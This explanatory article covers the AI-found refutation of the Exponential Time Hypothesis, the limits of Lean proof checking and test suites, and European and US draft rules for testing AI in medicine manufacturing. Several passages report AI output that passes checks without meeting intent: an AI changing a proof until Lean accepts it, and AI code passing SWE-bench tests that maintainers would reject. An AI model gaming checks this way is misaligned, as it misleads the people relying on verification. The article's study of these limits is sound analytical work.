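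### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to find out whether *n* on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm still needs exponentially many steps in the worst case, at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed number *c* above zero.

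OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Both companies' papers give a running time of roughly 2^(*n* × *r*), where *r* = log log *n* / √(log *n*). OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time, in which log log *n* is squared. The table shows *r* for both running times, using base-2 logarithms and leaving out constant factors.

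| Number of switches *n* | *r* in the papers | *r* in OpenAI's Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 1 | 4 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2^(2^32) | 0.0005 | 0.016 |

If ETH were true, *r* could never fall below some fixed *c*. In both columns it eventually falls below any number above zero, so the weaker Lean result is enough to refute ETH. But *r* falls so slowly that the algorithm has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version with the paper's running time tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and conditions), which no computer could store.

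The Lean proofs also counted steps differently from the papers. They used a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer, and the link between the two was informal. Mathematicians usually skip such links because they seem obvious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short calculation using only simple bit operations. Anyone in the field can see that it is fast, but proving this in Lean is very complicated. On 6 November an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, reported machine checks that closed the gap for both companies' proofs, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Some connecting steps are still in ordinary prose.

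People did relatively little of the checking and mostly worked on making the proofs readable, which took an OpenAI team ten days. At Anthropic, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements but did not compare them with the papers. Novaknown found no one named as having made that comparison for OpenAI, but Szeider had checked OpenAI's statement and published his findings the day after the announcement. He concluded that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker running time.

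### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Szeider's check matters because the kernel can't determine whether a statement means what its author intended. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents six small, deliberately misleading files. Most appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is a prime number. Lean reported a successful build for all six.

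| Trick | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a definition or type | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |
| Adding an axiom or leaving a placeholder in the proof | 2 | Listing everything the proof assumes |
| Skipping the kernel | 1 | Running the finished proof through a kernel again |

Honest mistakes can have the same effect as the first trick. The Xena Project post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false because whole numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, though the mistake is easy to miss. People would discover it quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and below 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

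Lean code can also be correct but cover less than a reader expects. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code included the paper's main theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the site's claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The site has since corrected them.

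Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the check doesn't show that the written argument was right. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. However, someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need the Lean proof to match the written one, as long as the Lean statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof.

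Developers can make the statement easier to check by keeping it in a short file, as Anthropic did for ETH. The tool Comparator then confirms that the long proof file proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. But a short statement can depend on long definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena Project post, nobody is known to have checked them all carefully, and the best evidence for them is the proof itself. A mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false, and therefore impossible to prove.

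### Axioms and the kernel

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but an author can add others, including false ones. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any placeholder left where a proof should be.

The kernel can also contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual definition. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted it too. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the version of nanoda used was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. Lean's developers fixed their kernel within an hour of receiving a bug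 report.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that got past the main kernel. Soon afterwards, an OpenAI researcher used AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can help, but not how often it does in ordinary use, because the researcher was deliberately searching for mistakes.

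Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command checks a proof with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has its own proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust because the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being asked to.

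### Proving that software cannot crash

The same method can prove facts about programs. This used to take years of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and had to fix some of them before it could complete a proof.

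For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs, built for RISC-V processors, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is valuable because memory errors are a common way for attackers to take over a computer. But the proof covers only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and it doesn't cover longer inputs or other ways of using the library. It also doesn't show that the library gives correct answers.

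Suppose a proof shows that a library for reading image files makes no memory errors on any file of up to 64 bytes. Tests could not try every such file, because there are 2^512 different files of exactly 64 bytes. The library could still turn every image upside down, or crash on a file of 65 bytes.

### Code that passes tests but not review

Most AI-written code has to pass tests, which check only a few inputs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how often code that passes is good enough to use. For its paper *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real problems from such projects and grades solutions with automatic tests.

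METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. This estimate adjusts for reviewers being strict and sometimes inconsistent. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR would therefore count a 34% approval rate for an AI's changes as half the human rate.

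Some rejected changes broke other parts of the software or didn't fully solve the problem, and the tests had missed these faults. Others worked but were poorly written or didn't follow the project's standards. Tests rarely check for these problems, which matter to the people who maintain the code. An earlier METR study in 2025 found a similar pattern on 18 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its solutions was ready to use without further work.

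The AI models in the 2026 study dated from 2024 and 2025, so today's models may do better. They also couldn't revise their code after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would. But the reasons for the disagreement don't depend on the model. Tests and proofs cover only what somebody thought to specify. A maintainer could reasonably reject code proven to be memory-safe because nobody else on the project can understand it.

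### Using a theorem and understanding it

Once Lean's kernel has accepted a theorem, other Lean programs can use it. Lean's main library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a new proof can cite any of them without proving it again. If a later Lean proof needed the faster running time from OpenAI's paper, the kernel would reject an attempt to derive it from the weaker Lean theorem, whereas a person who had read only the paper might assume that Lean had checked the faster running time.

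But a program can't detect when a definition doesn't match its usual meaning. In records that Novaknown quotes, Toledo accepts that no proof can settle whether Lean's version of ETH agrees with the usual one, so a person has to read both and judge. A program also can't determine whether a theorem is still worth using. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard" remains correct, and Lean would still accept it, but it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard. The problem may be hard anyway, so researchers have to look for new evidence case by case.

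People also want to know why ETH is false. Anthropic's paper appeared with a label stating that humans understood only "some parts" of it. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. A month later, according to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. The complexity theorists Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are studying OpenAI's proof and have proposed an online meeting about it before the end of 2026.

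Understanding the algorithm also helps people see where it stops being useful. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm offers no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through *n* cities. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, and translating the problem into 3-SAT adds so many switches that the new algorithm loses its advantage. With *n*² switches, for example, it would take about 2^(*n*² × *r*) steps, which is much more than 2ⁿ because *r* shrinks far more slowly than *n* grows.

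## A draft European rule for AI in medicine factories

A proof needs an exact specification, and nobody can specify exactly what a cracked glass vial looks like to a camera. A medicine manufacturer that wants a model to inspect vials therefore has to rely on tests. In July 2025 European regulators published Annex 22, a draft procedure for such tests. It would add six pages on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which medicine factories have to follow. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates.

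The draft covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static, so they don't keep learning during use, and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

### Testing a camera model

Suppose a factory fills vials with an injectable medicine, and inspectors look at every vial for defects. The company wants a camera model to take over, with a machine that removes any vial the model rejects. Under PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the company would go through these steps:

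1. *Describe the intended use.* An expert on the process approves a description of the task and of the images the model will receive, including rare variations. The company divides the images into subgroups, in this case cracked glass, particles in the liquid, loose caps and good vials.
2. *Set acceptance criteria.* The expert chooses measures such as sensitivity and the minimum values for each subgroup. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces.
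3. *Collect independent test data.* The developers must never have had access to these data, and the company records each time it uses them. A vial that appeared in training normally can't appear in the test, even in a new photograph. The labels must be highly reliable, for example because several experts checked them independently.
4. *Approve a test plan.* The plan fixes the measures, the criteria and every step of the test in advance. The company must justify any departure from it, including leaving out test data.
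5. *Run the test.* The system logs a confidence score for each result and the features of the image that contributed to it.
6. *Review the features.* Reviewers check that the model bases its decisions on relevant parts of the image.
7. *Control changes.* After any change to the model, the system or the vials, the company decides whether to test again and must justify a decision not to.

The second step requires the company to know how often its inspectors make mistakes. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. The company in this example has done so by mixing known defective vials with good ones.

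The next table shows invented test results. The test plan sets a confidence threshold of 0.90. If the model's confidence in its verdict is lower, it marks the vial "undecided" and an inspector takes over.

| | Vials tested | Inspectors alone reject | Model rejects | Undecided | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked glass | 400 | 95% | 394 | 4 | 2 |
| Particles | 400 | 85% | 310 | 60 | 30 |
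| Loose caps | 400 | 97% | 394 | 4 | 2 |
| Good vials | 4,000 | 2% | 30 | 120 | 3,850 |

Suppose that without the "undecided" option, the model would have rejected half of the undecided vials with cracks or loose caps, but only 10 of the 60 with particles. It would then have rejected 92.7% of all defective vials, slightly more than the inspectors' 92.3%, but only 80% of those with particles, compared with the inspectors' 85%. With a single criterion for all defects, the model would have passed despite this failure.

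With the option, the result depends on how the company counts undecided vials, which the draft doesn't specify. If the company leaves them out, the model rejects 310 of 340 vials with particles, or 91%, and passes. If the company counts them as missed, the model rejects only 78% and fails. The fairest measure is what happens to each vial in the end. If inspectors catch 85% of the 60 undecided vials, the factory will reject 361 of the 400 vials with particles, or 90%. But vials that are difficult for the model may also be difficult for people. If inspectors catch only half of the undecided vials, the share rejected falls to 85%, which is no better than before. The company therefore needs to test its inspectors on the undecided vials too.

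The draft also requires enough data in each subgroup. With 400 vials, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it is clearly better than 85%. With 50 vials, the margin would be about 8 points, and the test couldn't show an improvement over 85%. Collecting hundreds of vials with a rare defect may take a long time, and the regulators advise against using generative AI to create test images instead.

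A higher threshold would send more defective vials to inspectors, but also more good ones. At 0.90, the model is undecided about 3% of good vials, so inspectors would have to look at about 3,000 in a batch of 100,000. The company should choose the threshold using data other than the test data. If it tried several thresholds on the test data and kept the best, the result would look better than the model's performance in use.

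Reviewing the features can reveal errors that don't show up in the test results. Suppose the developers photographed all the cracked vials on the same scratched tray, both for training and for the test. The model could score well by recognising the scratch. A heat map, which shows the parts of an image that influenced the result, would highlight the tray.

Once the model is in use, the company must monitor its performance and check that the images still resemble those in the description. For example, a rise in the share of undecided vials from 3% to 8% in a week might mean that a lamp is failing. A new glass supplier would count as a change, and the company would have to consider retesting the model even if the model were the same.

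### When a person makes the decision

The draft has different rules for a model that advises a person. If the company has tested such a model less thoroughly, it must describe the operator's responsibility as part of the intended use. It must also monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process" and keep records. Depending on the risk and on how much testing the model has had, the operator may have to review every result.

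The draft rule lets a company replace some testing of the model with checks by people. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case in which such checks missed a problem. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal procedure in its factories. Its quality team approved every rating. A later review found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the words the tool associated with high risk, such as "sterile", were missing. Each rating had looked plausible, and reviewers saw the pattern only when they compared several months of results.

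The draft lists geographical site as a possible subgroup for testing. A test with the site as a subgroup would probably have exposed the problem, which checking individual results did not reveal, before anyone used the tool there.

People may also be worse at finding defects that a model has missed, as the British mammography readers were with cancers, where their sensitivity fell by about 45%. If vial inspectors who catch 85% of vials with particles when working alone were affected in the same way, they would catch only 47% of those the model had wrongly accepted. The table shows how many vials with particles the model and an inspector would reject together, assuming that the inspector never overrules a correct rejection.

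| Vials with particles that the model misses | Vials with particles that the pair rejects |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 28% | 85% |
| 50% | 73% |

The pair does better than an inspector alone only if the model misses less than about 28%. The company can't know whether it does without testing the model, so human review is a poor substitute for testing. The model's verdicts may influence inspectors less in a factory, and if they had no influence, the pair would never do worse than an inspector alone.

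Monitoring the operators can help measure the effect. The company could occasionally give inspectors a vial that contains particles but that the system shows as accepted. With 20 such vials, an inspector who still caught 85% would find about 17, while one who caught 47% would find about nine. Detecting a drop from 85% to 80% would take several hundred vials. More generally, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains that checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings.

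### The dispute over generative models

The draft covers only deterministic models, so it excludes generative AI, including language models, from critical applications. Companies may use generative AI for less critical work if qualified staff make sure the outputs are suitable.

A deterministic model can still be unreliable. For example, a camera model may accept the same cracked vial every time. Drapeau notes that drug companies already validate processes that vary, such as tests on living cells. But he gives stronger reasons why language models don't fit the draft's procedure. A manufacturer usually can't inspect a supplier's training data, so it can't show that its test cases are new to the model. The model's explanation of an answer may not reflect how it produced the answer. The supplier may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing, so that earlier test results no longer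 apply. Confidence scores would also miss some errors, because a wrong answer with a high score would not be marked "undecided".

The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that commenters often objected to banning particular technologies outright. Industry associations wanted permission to use language models even in critical applications, with controls that depend on the risk. Many comments also asked for a section on training data and bias. *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, by the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, lists the Brier score among the key measures. This score would help check the confidence scores that the "undecided" threshold depends on. The draft's own examples, such as sensitivity and precision, measure only whether the model's verdicts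 are correct.

Ib Alstrup of the Danish Medicines Agency leads the drafting group. In a December 2025 talk (summarised by McGhee, 2026, in *Innovation and Regulation*), he described three options: keep the ban, allow language models if people check the output, or allow them with technical safeguards. He raised doubts about whether people would stay vigilant when checking.

In a May 2026 interview, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafters were considering whether to classify models by their effect on patients and products instead of by whether they are deterministic (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group discussed it in private on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the experts,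 including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and the wording on generative models may change. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

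### The American approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its own draft guidance in January 2025. It covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Instead of setting one procedure for a class of models, the FDA proposes judging whether a model is credible enough for a stated use. For the vial camera, the seven steps might look like this:

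1. *Define the question.* Does this vial have a defect?
2. *Define the context of use.* The company states what the model will do and what other evidence will inform the decision. For example, a laboratory may also examine a sample from each batch.
3. *Assess the risk.* This depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. *Plan the assessment.* A riskier use needs stronger evidence.
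5. *Carry out the plan.*
6. *Document the results,* including any departures from the plan.
7. *Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.* If it isn't, the company can improve the model or add other evidence so that less depends on it.

Both drafts start with a specific use and require a plan before the test. The main difference is that the FDA adjusts the amount of evidence to the risk and doesn't exclude any type of model in advance. This flexibility leaves companies less certain about what evidence will be enough. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* that the FDA received more than 100 comments, some asking for clearer rules on risk assessment, generative AI and the responsibilities of suppliers. Drapeau still described the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

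The FDA has already used older rules to act against careless use of AI. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to the manufacturer Purolea, which had used AI to write product specifications and master production records, the standard instructions for making a product. Drapeau reports that Purolea used these documents without adequate review by its quality unit, the staff responsible for approving them. The regulation the FDA cited requires this approval regardless of who or what writes the documents.

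The European draft would probably rule out using a language model to write specifications, because specifications directly affect product quality. The American regulation allows it if the quality unit reviews the result properly. People may be better suited to reviewing specifications than to checking 100,000 vials, because a factory has far fewer specifications and a reviewer can compare each limit with laboratory data. But a reviewer's signature doesn't show that they made the comparison. Drapeau recommends testing whether reviewers catch specific errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure.
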